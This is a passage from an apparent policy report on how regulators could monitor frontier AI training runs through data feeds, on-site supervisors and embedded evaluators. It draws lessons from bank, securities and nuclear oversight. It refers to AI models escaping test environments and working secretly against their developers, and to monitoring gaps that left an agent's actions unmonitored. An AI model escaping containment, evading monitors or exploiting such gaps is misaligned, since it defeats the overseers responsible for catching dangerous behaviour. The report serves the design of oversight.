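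The classifiers that recognise training make this conflict worse, because they need many readings a second from each chip. A developer could run such a classifier inside the cluster and send out only its output, such as "training" or "not training". That would take almost no capacity, but the regulator would have to trust a machine in the developer's building.

Alternatively, the developer could store the detailed readings for a few months and release an extract when the summary looks wrong. Offshore operators do something similar, mainly because satellite connections have limited capacity. One operator told the National Academies committee that a rig produced more than 6,000 data streams and that the company sent about 60 of them ashore. The committee found that onshore staff often lacked the context to understand the data. An AI regulator with only a summary would have the same difficulty,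 so it would need to get the detailed readings within hours rather than after weeks of correspondence.

### Break-ins at regulators

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 American banks. On 11 February 2025, Microsoft told the agency about unusual activity between an administrative account and staff mailboxes. The next day the OCC confirmed that an intruder was using the account and disabled it. By then the intruder had been reading emails for 21 months, since about May 2023. The theft covered more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails, according to Banking Dive, citing Bloomberg's report on a draft letter to Congress.

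The OCC's first public notice, on 26 February, gave little sign of how serious the breach was. It reported "a limited number of affected email accounts" and no indication of any effect on the financial sector (OCC 2025). On 8 April the OCC notified Congress of a major incident and said the emails included highly sensitive information that it used in its examinations about the financial condition of banks. The agency's acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

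Many banks learned of the breach from the press, as Sagalow (2025) reported for S&P Global. Hood's letter to their chief executives, dated 14 April, came 61 days after the OCC confirmed the intrusion. Banks must tell the OCC about a serious computer incident of their own within 36 hours.

JPMorgan Chase and BNY then paused electronic sharing with the agency, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citi did not, because it had not routinely emailed classified information to the agency, a source told Banking Dive.

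If the OCC had depended on a live feed, it could have lost contact with three of the country's biggest banks at about the same time. An AI developer would have just as good a reason to disconnect from a regulator that had lost the developer's data. The law should therefore settle in advance whether a developer may disconnect and what it must provide instead. The OCC had no such arrangement. According to a letter from four financial trade associations, published by the securities industry association SIFMA (2025), some OCC examiners kept asking for sensitive data through the existing channels while banks were disconnecting.

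The OCC also had dedicated systems for exchanging files with banks. It ordered a check of them after the breach, but the intrusion it confirmed was in ordinary email. Protecting a monitoring feed does little to keep its readings secret if officials copy them into messages to one another, as they naturally would when something looked wrong.

This was one of several such incidents at US agencies:

- In December 2024, the Treasury Department discovered an intrusion. Hackers allegedly linked to the Chinese government had entered through a supplier's remote support service, according to American Banker's *OCC falls victim to major cybersecurity breach*.
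- In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that an employee had forwarded records on about 256,000 consumers to a personal email account. Its inspector general reported in 2025 that the bureau still lacked proper limits on access to confidential information from the companies it supervised.
- In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and copied company results before publication. Traders made at least $4.1 million from them, the SEC later alleged.
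- In January 2024, intruders entered a system where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence of theft. It had encrypted the records, and the intruders' access did not extend to the keys.

These cases involved different weaknesses, so no single defence would have prevented them all. Encryption protected the chemical plants' records but would not have helped the OCC, because a mail system decrypts messages for any account with permission to read them. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by storing encryption keys separately and requiring two officials to approve any large download.

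Short retention periods give only limited protection. If the OCC had deleted every email after 90 days, the intruder could have taken only three months of old messages in May 2023 instead of several years' worth, but could still have copied each new message over the next 21 months. Deletion works best when the regulator also detects intruders quickly. It also removes records that investigators may need. OpenAI, for example, had to search records going back more than two months to trace the behaviour behind the July 2026 attack.

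### Who should hold the data

In July 2026, the OCC and the other two federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), began trying to avoid collecting banks' most sensitive documents. Under their *Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach for the Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026), a bank can identify documents such as network diagrams, detailed results of security tests and succession plans as highly sensitive. Examiners may then read them at the bank, view them on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. They can still take a copy if they need one for the record and their superiors approve.

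The agencies also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours, a pledge that ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) described as new. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) counts the 72 hours from discovery. The statement itself is looser, starting the count only once an agency has a reasonable basis to believe a breach has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. The OCC took weeks to work that out in its own case.

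Access to data could follow any of three models:

| Who holds the detailed data | Closest example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, which lets officials log in | Offshore wells; sensitive bank documents since July 2026 | A break-in at the regulator exposes little | The developer can cut off access and see what officials look at |
| An independent body | The Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of US stock and options orders | Neither side can withdraw or change the data alone | One break-in can expose every developer |
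| The government | Bank documents in the OCC's email | Officials can compare companies at any hour | One break-in can expose every developer, and they may not hear of it for weeks |

A central store adds risk because the developers keep their own copies anyway. Suppose six developers and the regulator's store each have a 5% chance of a break-in every year. Without the central store, the expected number of thefts of a developer's data is 0.3 a year. With it, the number doubles to 0.6, because a thief who breaks into the central store gets the data of all six developers. That probably also makes it a more attractive target than any single developer.

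An independent body doesn't remove this problem. Stock exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator run the Consolidated Audit Trail, and the SEC can search it. After years of complaints that the data could be stolen, the SEC in 2025 exempted brokers from sending the audit trail the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors. Collecting less data was the most effective protection, and it would work for any of the three models.

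The banks' trade associations want to go further than the regulators. In SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only*, they recommend screen-sharing, restricting documents to examiners who can show a need for them, and providing samples instead of complete records. The accompanying framework, SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), would limit requests to information material to a supervisor's duties. A summary in Independent Banker's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* argues that even encrypted email and regulators' own portals carry significant risks.

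The security argument is sound, but supervised companies also have an interest in showing less. Officials should choose the samples themselves, because a developer could leave out the ones that mattered. The developer should not be able to refuse a request just because it considers the detail unnecessary.

Leaving all the data with the developer would also be a mistake, because the developer's own systems may have failed, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. It seems best for the developer to keep the detailed readings and logs, and for the regulator to receive hashes of them and its own copy of the short list of safety signals. The hashes would be useless to a thief, and although the signals would still be worth stealing, they would amount to gigabytes at most, rather than the 138 terabytes that the detailed feed would produce in 100 days.

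### False readings and lost contact

Signatures and serial numbers can show that nobody changed or removed a reading in transit. They cannot detect interference with a sensor before it signs the reading. In 2009, a US grand jury indicted an oil worker for allegedly disabling a computer system that checked for leaks on three platforms off California. An employee with similar access could instead leave a system running and make it falsely report that nothing was wrong.

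A separate sensor offers some protection if different people maintain it and its data travels by another route. For example, a power meter on the building's supply could report over a mobile network. The meter would not show what the model is doing, but if it read 140 megawatts while the main feed showed a paused run, one of them would be wrong.

False readings could also make a run look more dangerous than it is. A competitor or hostile government that obtained a signing key could forge a serious alert to try to make the regulator halt the run. Officials should therefore confirm an alert with the developer through a separate channel before acting on it. Confirming by telephone takes a few minutes.

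Since the regulator cannot tell from its end why a feed has stopped, rules for lost contact could increase the developer's duties as the gap gets longer:

- after five minutes, both sides receive an automatic warning;
- after an hour, the developer must explain the gap and report the main readings by another route;
- after a day, the developer must admit an inspector or pause the run.

The rules would also have to limit the total length of the gaps. Otherwise a developer could disconnect for 23 hours every day without reaching the final stage. If the feed had to work 99.9% of the time, the gaps in a 100-day run could total at most 2.4 hours. The collectors should keep signing and storing readings during a gap, so that the developer can send them afterwards and officials can check that none are missing.

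If a run stopped automatically whenever contact was lost, anyone who could cut a cable could stop a frontier run. At $5 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $500,000 an hour, or $12 million a day. Something similar happened in 2021, when criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers and the company disconnected some of the systems that monitored and controlled the pipeline as a precaution. The whole pipeline stopped, and petrol ran short across the south-eastern United States. An immediate stop makes more sense when contact is lost while a serious alert is open, because waiting is then much more dangerous.

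### Does a feed add much risk to a connected cluster?

The best-known guidance on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published in 2024. They described 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They advised developers to keep the weights in a few closely monitored places, give fewer people access and strengthen every interface to them. For the highest level, which they considered unachievable at the time, they also called for physical limits on outgoing bandwidth and completely isolated networks for training.

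Some of these security measures have become normal practice. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to keep a register of where they store weights, and to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit.

A summary feed of 1 kilobit per second is well within the advice on bandwidth, but a feed of 128 megabits per second would undermine it. Any feed conflicts with the advice to have fewer interfaces, though how much depends on what the collectors measure. A power meter doesn't read the weights, but a program that computes hashes of them must, so it needs as much protection as the training software.

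Frontier clusters are already connected to other networks, which answers the objection a developer might make to any new connection, however slow. Staff log in from elsewhere, software and training data come in, and some operators already stream chip readings to Nvidia's cloud service. A thief with access to an ordinary 10-gigabit connection could copy the weights within minutes and would have no reason to use a summary feed.

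This is a good answer for most clusters today, but it will become weaker as developers improve their security. Suppose a cluster has 50 outside connections, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a break-in every year. Adding a feed with the same risk raises the yearly chance of at least one break-in from about 4.9% to 5.0%. If the developer has reduced the connections to two, the feed raises that chance from 0.2% to 0.3%, a 50% increase. A one-way gateway should make the feed safer than an ordinary connection, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

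A feed also differs from the developer's other links in two ways that the number of connections doesn't reflect. A developer can close or redesign its own connections whenever it finds a weakness, but it would need the regulator's consent to change one that the law requires. And if every developer had to use the same equipment, an attacker who found one flaw could use it against all of them. The regulator could reduce both problems by specifying what the feed must deliver and letting developers choose among several approved designs. It should also let a developer who finds a flaw disconnect at once, provided the developer reports the readings another way.

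The answer doesn't address theft from the regulator, since that risk is the same however many connections the cluster has. Developers have a strong case for demanding that the regulator meet the same security standard as they do and submit to outside testing. If a developer eventually isolates its training network completely, even a one-way feed may be hard to justify for the most sensitive readings. Officials could instead view those readings in the developer's building, as bank examiners now do with the most sensitive documents.

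## Who reads the feed and what they can do

Stock market and nuclear power regulators already receive data feeds from the companies they oversee. They use these feeds mainly to investigate misconduct and check how companies handle emergencies, and they leave the fastest decisions to the companies and to automatic rules. An AI regulator would probably have to do the same.

### From a reading to an order

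A reading becomes a decision in five steps. The times below are for an urgent alert, such as traffic leaving a sealed test environment. They are illustrative, because no agency seems to have published a procedure for AI training.

| Step | Who does it | Expertise | Time | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Software, which a few engineers maintain | The normal range of each signal | 1 minute | To receive the data |
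| Alert | A duty officer | Whether the sensor works and other signals agree | 10 minutes | To call the developer at any hour |
| Human review | An analyst | AI training, computer security and this developer's systems | 1 hour | To open the developer's stored logs |
| Question to the developer | The official responsible for that developer | What a complete answer would contain | 30 minutes | To compel an answer and punish a false one |
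| Order to pause | A senior official, with a lawyer on call | The danger of continuing and the cost of stopping | 30 minutes | To stop a run at once and hold a hearing afterwards |

The five steps take 131 minutes, about twice as long as OpenAI allows its own staff. Even when OpenAI missed its target in September 2026, it stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A regulator alerted at the same moment would have ordered a pause only about 20 minutes sooner. For urgent alerts, the regulator is therefore a backstop for a developer that fails to act. The analyst has more time for less urgent signals, and can spend several days on a checkpoint that does unexpectedly well on a test of hacking ability.

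Someone has to be on duty day and night. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,700 of them, so each post takes about five people. Keeping one duty officer and one analyst on shift would take ten or eleven. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has such a post, held by a Headquarters Operations Officer who takes urgent reports from power plants. The vast majority of these reports do not require the agency's incident response programme, according to NRC guidance.

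The analyst is probably the hardest of these people to find. OpenAI's staff misjudged the alert of 27 June 2026, although they knew far more about the evaluation than an official would have.

### How many alerts would be real

Suppose the software checks 20 runs once a minute, which makes about 10.5 million checks a year. The share of alerts that are real is

r × d / (r × d + n × f),

where r is the number of real events a year, d is the share of them that the software detects, n is the number of checks and f is the chance that a check raises a false alarm. With one false alarm per 100,000 checks, two real events and 90% detection, the software raises 105 false alerts and 1.8 real ones. Only 1.7% of the alerts are real.

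An alert every three or four days isn't much work, but the duty officer sees 58 false alerts for each real one and may stop taking them seriously. False alerts also increase with the number of signals. If the software checked eight signals separately at the same rate, it would raise 841 a year.

The regulator could set a stricter threshold or wait for a second signal to confirm the first:

| Design | False alerts a year | Real events detected, out of 2 | Share of alerts that are real |
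|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 105 | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| Stricter threshold: a tenth of the false alarms, 80% detection | 10.5 | 1.6 | 13% |
| Second signal that confirms 1% of false alarms and 90% of detected events | 1.05 | 1.62 | 61% |
| Second signal that confirms 20% of false alarms and 90% of detected events | 21 | 1.62 | 7% |

The last row shows why the second signal should come from separate equipment. If both signals pass through the same network, one fault can trigger both, so the second adds little.

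Every improvement in the table also means missing more real events. Requiring two signals instead of one raises the chance of missing at least one of the two events from 19% to 34%. The regulator can avoid most of this loss by waking somebody at night only when two signals fire together, and having an analyst review single signals the next morning.

Financial regulators find even fewer cases per alert. The Nasdaq stock exchange's surveillance team reviewed 387,260 alerts in 2015 and referred 689 suspected cases for further investigation, or one for every 562 alerts, according to Markets Media.

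These results depend heavily on how often real events happen, which nobody outside the companies knows. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the 20 runs produced 80 real events in a year, the single signal would detect 72 of them, and 41% of its alerts would be real.

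### Two feeds that regulators already read

#### Securities trading

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation, partly because the trading records were scattered across many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to combine such records in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

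Exchanges and brokers report every order, change, cancellation and trade to the CAT. The *CAT Fact Sheet* (2025) from Better Markets, an advocacy group that supports the system, counts 26 exchanges, 109 alternative trading systems and more than 3,300 brokers and dealers under the SEC's oversight. The CAT collects over 400 billion data points a day and took 14 years to become fully operational, according to Sherwood News' *The SEC’s state-of-the-art market monitoring system is fully operational after 14 years*.

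The CAT runs continuously, but firms don't have to report to it in real time. The SEC first proposed real-time reporting for most events, then gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day, partly because of cost. According to WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?*, an early SEC estimate put the cost to the industry at about $4 billion, plus $2.1 billion a year, though one group of technology companies offered to build a system for under $100 million.

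One of the main readers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA has said it processes roughly 60 billion market events a day with software and specialist analysts. The software looks for patterns such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand. It can do this because every firm reports the same fields in the same format. Firms must also synchronise their clocks, and FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail* lists guidance on this duty. AI developers would need a similar rule for the timestamps in their logs.

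The clearest benefit of the CAT is that officials can reconstruct events afterwards. SEC staff used it, for example, to study the surge in GameStop shares in January 2021. There seems to be no public figure for how much misconduct it has prevented.

Stock exchanges rely on simple automatic rules when they must act within seconds. If a share's price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, they suspend trading in it for five minutes without needing an official's approval. An AI developer's automatic stop similarly halts a training run without waiting for an official, and a regulator would use the feed to check whether the stop worked.

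#### Nuclear emergencies

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the NRC received its data by telephone. This was slow and took up experts' time, according to the NRC's 2022 guide *Emergency Response Data System*. Errors were common, and a wrong figure could send experts after a problem that did not exist.

Before designing a replacement, the NRC asked what its own role in an accident should be. It decided that its main job was to monitor whether the plant's operator recommended the right protection for people nearby. It then chose four kinds of data to suit that job:

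- the state of the reactor core and its cooling system;
- conditions inside the containment building;
- the rate at which radioactivity is escaping;
- the weather, which determines where the radioactivity will go.

For one common type of reactor, this comes to 23 types of reading. Each reactor sends its own stream, and the operator should mark each reading as, for example, validated, questionable or bad. An AI regulator could sensibly work in the same order, settling which decisions its officials will make before choosing what to collect.

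The system, known as ERDS, stays off during normal operation. The operator must switch it on within an hour of declaring an "Alert", the second lowest of four emergency levels. The NRC's operations centre in Maryland, its regional offices and state agencies near the plant then read the data. They also use the system in drills, with archived or simulated readings.

The NRC says the system provides more reliable data and improves its ability to keep others accurately informed. Its guide does not describe any decision that the data changed. Such an effect would be hard to show because serious reactor accidents are rare.

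ERDS can stay off most of the time because the NRC has other ways to watch a plant, including inspectors stationed at every site. An AI regulator that copied only the feed would depend on the developer to declare an emergency. OpenAI would probably not have declared one on 27 June, when its staff decided the evaluation could continue. A better arrangement would keep the short list of safety signals on all the time and open a more detailed stream after certain events, such as a confirmed takeover of an internal service. The regulator should also be able to open the detailed stream without waiting for the developer.

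Both feeds took more than a decade to build. The original ERDS began operating in 1991 and 1992, over 12 years after Three Mile Island. A feed for AI training could be much smaller than the CAT, but if an agency waited for a serious accident before starting to build one, it could end up monitoring obsolete training methods.

### Officials who can ask questions

Supervision gives officials much broader access than a feed does. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, attend meetings and interview staff at any level. They can respond by giving informal advice, requiring changes or delaying a product.

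This discretion is useful when nobody can write good detailed rules in advance. Wills argues that the serious risks from AI are still partly speculative, so officials should build expertise and watch for early signs before imposing rigid requirements. Under his proposal, the law would require developers to accept supervision before training a model above a compute threshold. Officials would begin with regular reports and spread good safety practices among companies. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a model's release, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

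Discretion also gives officials power that is hard to check. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore accepts supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify the risk, and supervision could achieve the goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

Another argument for supervision is that automated feeds work best with standardised data, such as trading records. They can't show why a developer's staff dismissed a warning, or whether staff disagreed about it. Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues, describing the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks in 2015, gave the example of an official asking managers how they became comfortable with a decision. A feed could have shown that OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July 2026, but an official would have had to ask staff why they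 thought this was safe.

Predictable data is also easier to manipulate. If a developer knows that a certain rate of misbehaviour triggers an alert, it can adjust its detector so that the reported rate stays just below that level. Preparing for an official who may ask about anything is harder.

This kind of attention takes many people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank groups. A similarly small number of companies develop frontier AI, so a dedicated team for each would be practical for now.

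Supervisors with access and discretion may still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that officials had seen the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. A supervisor of AI training runs would need a deadline for resolving each warning, with any that missed it going automatically to someone more senior.

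### Embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun to voluntarily admit outsiders who can ask questions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access inside a developer. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He said evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

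The promises went well beyond earlier practice. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account (METR, 2026).

#### Anthropic

Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors should not have other significant business with the developers they examine.

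On 15 October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit, office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise publicly. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and some need its approval to publish.

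Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fairly describes the access, but a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't end the examination.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

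METR's access is the most relevant to a feed. Under the published terms, as reported in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and the output of OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors. A regulator would want similar signals, though METR receives them for research and not as a continuing stream.

Critics say the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two appear to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally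 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the access over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These points are reasonable for a first attempt, and the company's access terms are at least public. But no regulator could require OpenAI to restore the original terms if it later narrowed the access.

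#### What evaluators can find

An earlier trial shows that people on site can find problems that a feed would not show. Between 21 July and 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. A regulator relying on the system's alerts would have seen nothing wrong, because unmonitored actions produce no alerts.

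Short visits have the opposite weakness. A researcher who leaves on 11 August cannot notice an escape on 20 September. A feed, evaluators and government supervisors therefore suit different tasks:

| | Feed to a regulator | Embedded evaluators | Government supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon they can notice a problem | Minutes | Days to months | Hours to weeks |
| Can they pursue an unexpected question? | No | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes |
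| Who decides what they see? | Law or agreement | The developer, by agreement | Law |
| Can they stop a run? | Only if officials have a separate power | No | Yes, if the law allows it |

### The power to pause a run

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how a government might control training. The proposal adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a new agency would have to approve each run before it started.

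The developer's application would describe the model, the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. The developer would also predict the model's performance at various checkpoints, with a range for each prediction. If officials could not verify that the predictions were reasonable, they would probably refuse permission.

During training, the developer would test each checkpoint and compare the result with its prediction. If it had predicted a score of 30% to 40% on a hacking test and the checkpoint scored 52%, it would have to revise its later predictions. If it now expected a much more capable model, it would also have to strengthen its safety and security. A board of officials and independent experts could halt the run in extreme cases, for example if the model matched the best existing systems only a third of the way through training and was still improving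 fast. The board could also pause a run if it would not have approved the revised predictions at the start.

The scheme gives developers a reason to predict honestly, because predicting too much ability leads to unnecessary precautions and predicting too little risks a pause. Forecasts are least reliable for new abilities and for reinforcement learning. Salvador accepts that particularly novel models may need wide ranges, which developers could narrow as training proceeds. But a wide range rarely triggers a review, so the check could be weakest for the models that most need it.

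Salvador relies on checkpoint tests and routine inspections, not a live feed. A feed could cover the time between tests. It would be more useful for detecting a model that escapes its environment than for measuring its abilities.

#### Stopping quickly and fairly

American law allows some officials to act before holding a hearing. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, and the mine's owner can contest the order afterwards. Inspectors from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) can shut down a single piece of offshore equipment or a whole facility. No US agency has an explicit power like this over AI training.

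Training is easier to interrupt safely than many industrial processes. A developer can restart a run from its last checkpoint and loses mainly time, while a nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. Frequent pauses would still be expensive. At the earlier figure of $500,000 an hour for 100,000 idle chips, a six-hour stop costs $3 million. If the regulator stopped a run for six hours after each of the 105 false alerts in the example, the yearly cost would be $315 million. With the better second signal, the yearly cost would be about $3 million.

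A regulator could also order the developer to do something less drastic than pausing the whole run, such as cutting the model's access to tools, closing one test environment or keeping a checkpoint from wider internal use. Any of these might contain the problem while the rest of the run continued. Neither these measures nor a full pause would undo a break-in at another company or recover stolen weights.

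### Objections to official monitoring

Developers might take less care if they believed the government was also watching. After an accident, a company could argue that officials had seen the same alert and raised no concern. The law can reduce this problem by stating that the regulator's silence is not approval and that the developer still has the duty to stop a dangerous run. The NRC and BSEE leave the company in charge of its own equipment. But in practice, an official who could have ordered a pause and did not will share some of the blame. The regulator should therefore record who reviewed each serious alert and, if they decided not to act, why.

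Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee, is a more persistent difficulty. It can happen because officials hope for a job at the company or because they spend so much time with its staff. Wills thinks the danger is particularly acute when companies can pay far more than the government, as AI developers can. Bank regulators guard against capture by moving examiners between banks every few years, making them wait before joining a bank they supervised, and examining the same issue at several banks at once. A feed makes this kind of comparison across companies easier if its signals are standardised.

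Embedded evaluators face similar pressure. OpenAI chose its own assessors and had considered buying one of them, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly declined. Paying officials through a general levy on the industry would prevent a company from choosing its examiner, though it would not remove the risk of capture.

A government could also misuse the power to pause. It might delay a company that had criticised it, or pass information from the feed to a favoured competitor. This risk is serious in the United States, given the planned transfer of AI testing officials to the White House. Congress could require written reasons for every pause, make each one expire after 72 hours unless an independent panel extended it, and require publication of the orders once they were no longer sensitive. These limits would protect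 companies better against unfair orders than against informal pressure, because a company might comply rather than anger officials who could stop its next run. The risk is a good reason to begin with a feed and a right to ask questions, and to limit any power to pause to a few defined emergencies.

The cost looks manageable. Six teams of 15 people, plus the round-the-clock desk, would need about 100 staff, who would cost $30 million a year at $300,000 each, including overheads. That is three times the budget of the existing federal testing centre, but less than a tenth of the $350 million that renting chips for one large run might cost. Six developers could cover it with annual fees of $5 million each. Recruitment is likely to be harder than funding, because the agency would need people the developers also want to hire.

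Finally, a feed may reassure people when it shouldn't. At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room led operators to believe that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Similarly, a status of "monitoring active" would not prove that the monitor could detect an escape.

The regulator can partly answer this objection by testing the whole chain without warning. It could arrange a harmless imitation of an escape at each developer, then record how long the alert took to arrive and whether the run stopped. Four tests a year at each of six developers would make 24. If the system detected all 24, the regulator could be 95% confident that it detects at least 88% of events like those in the tests. The regulator would still know very little about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to imitate.
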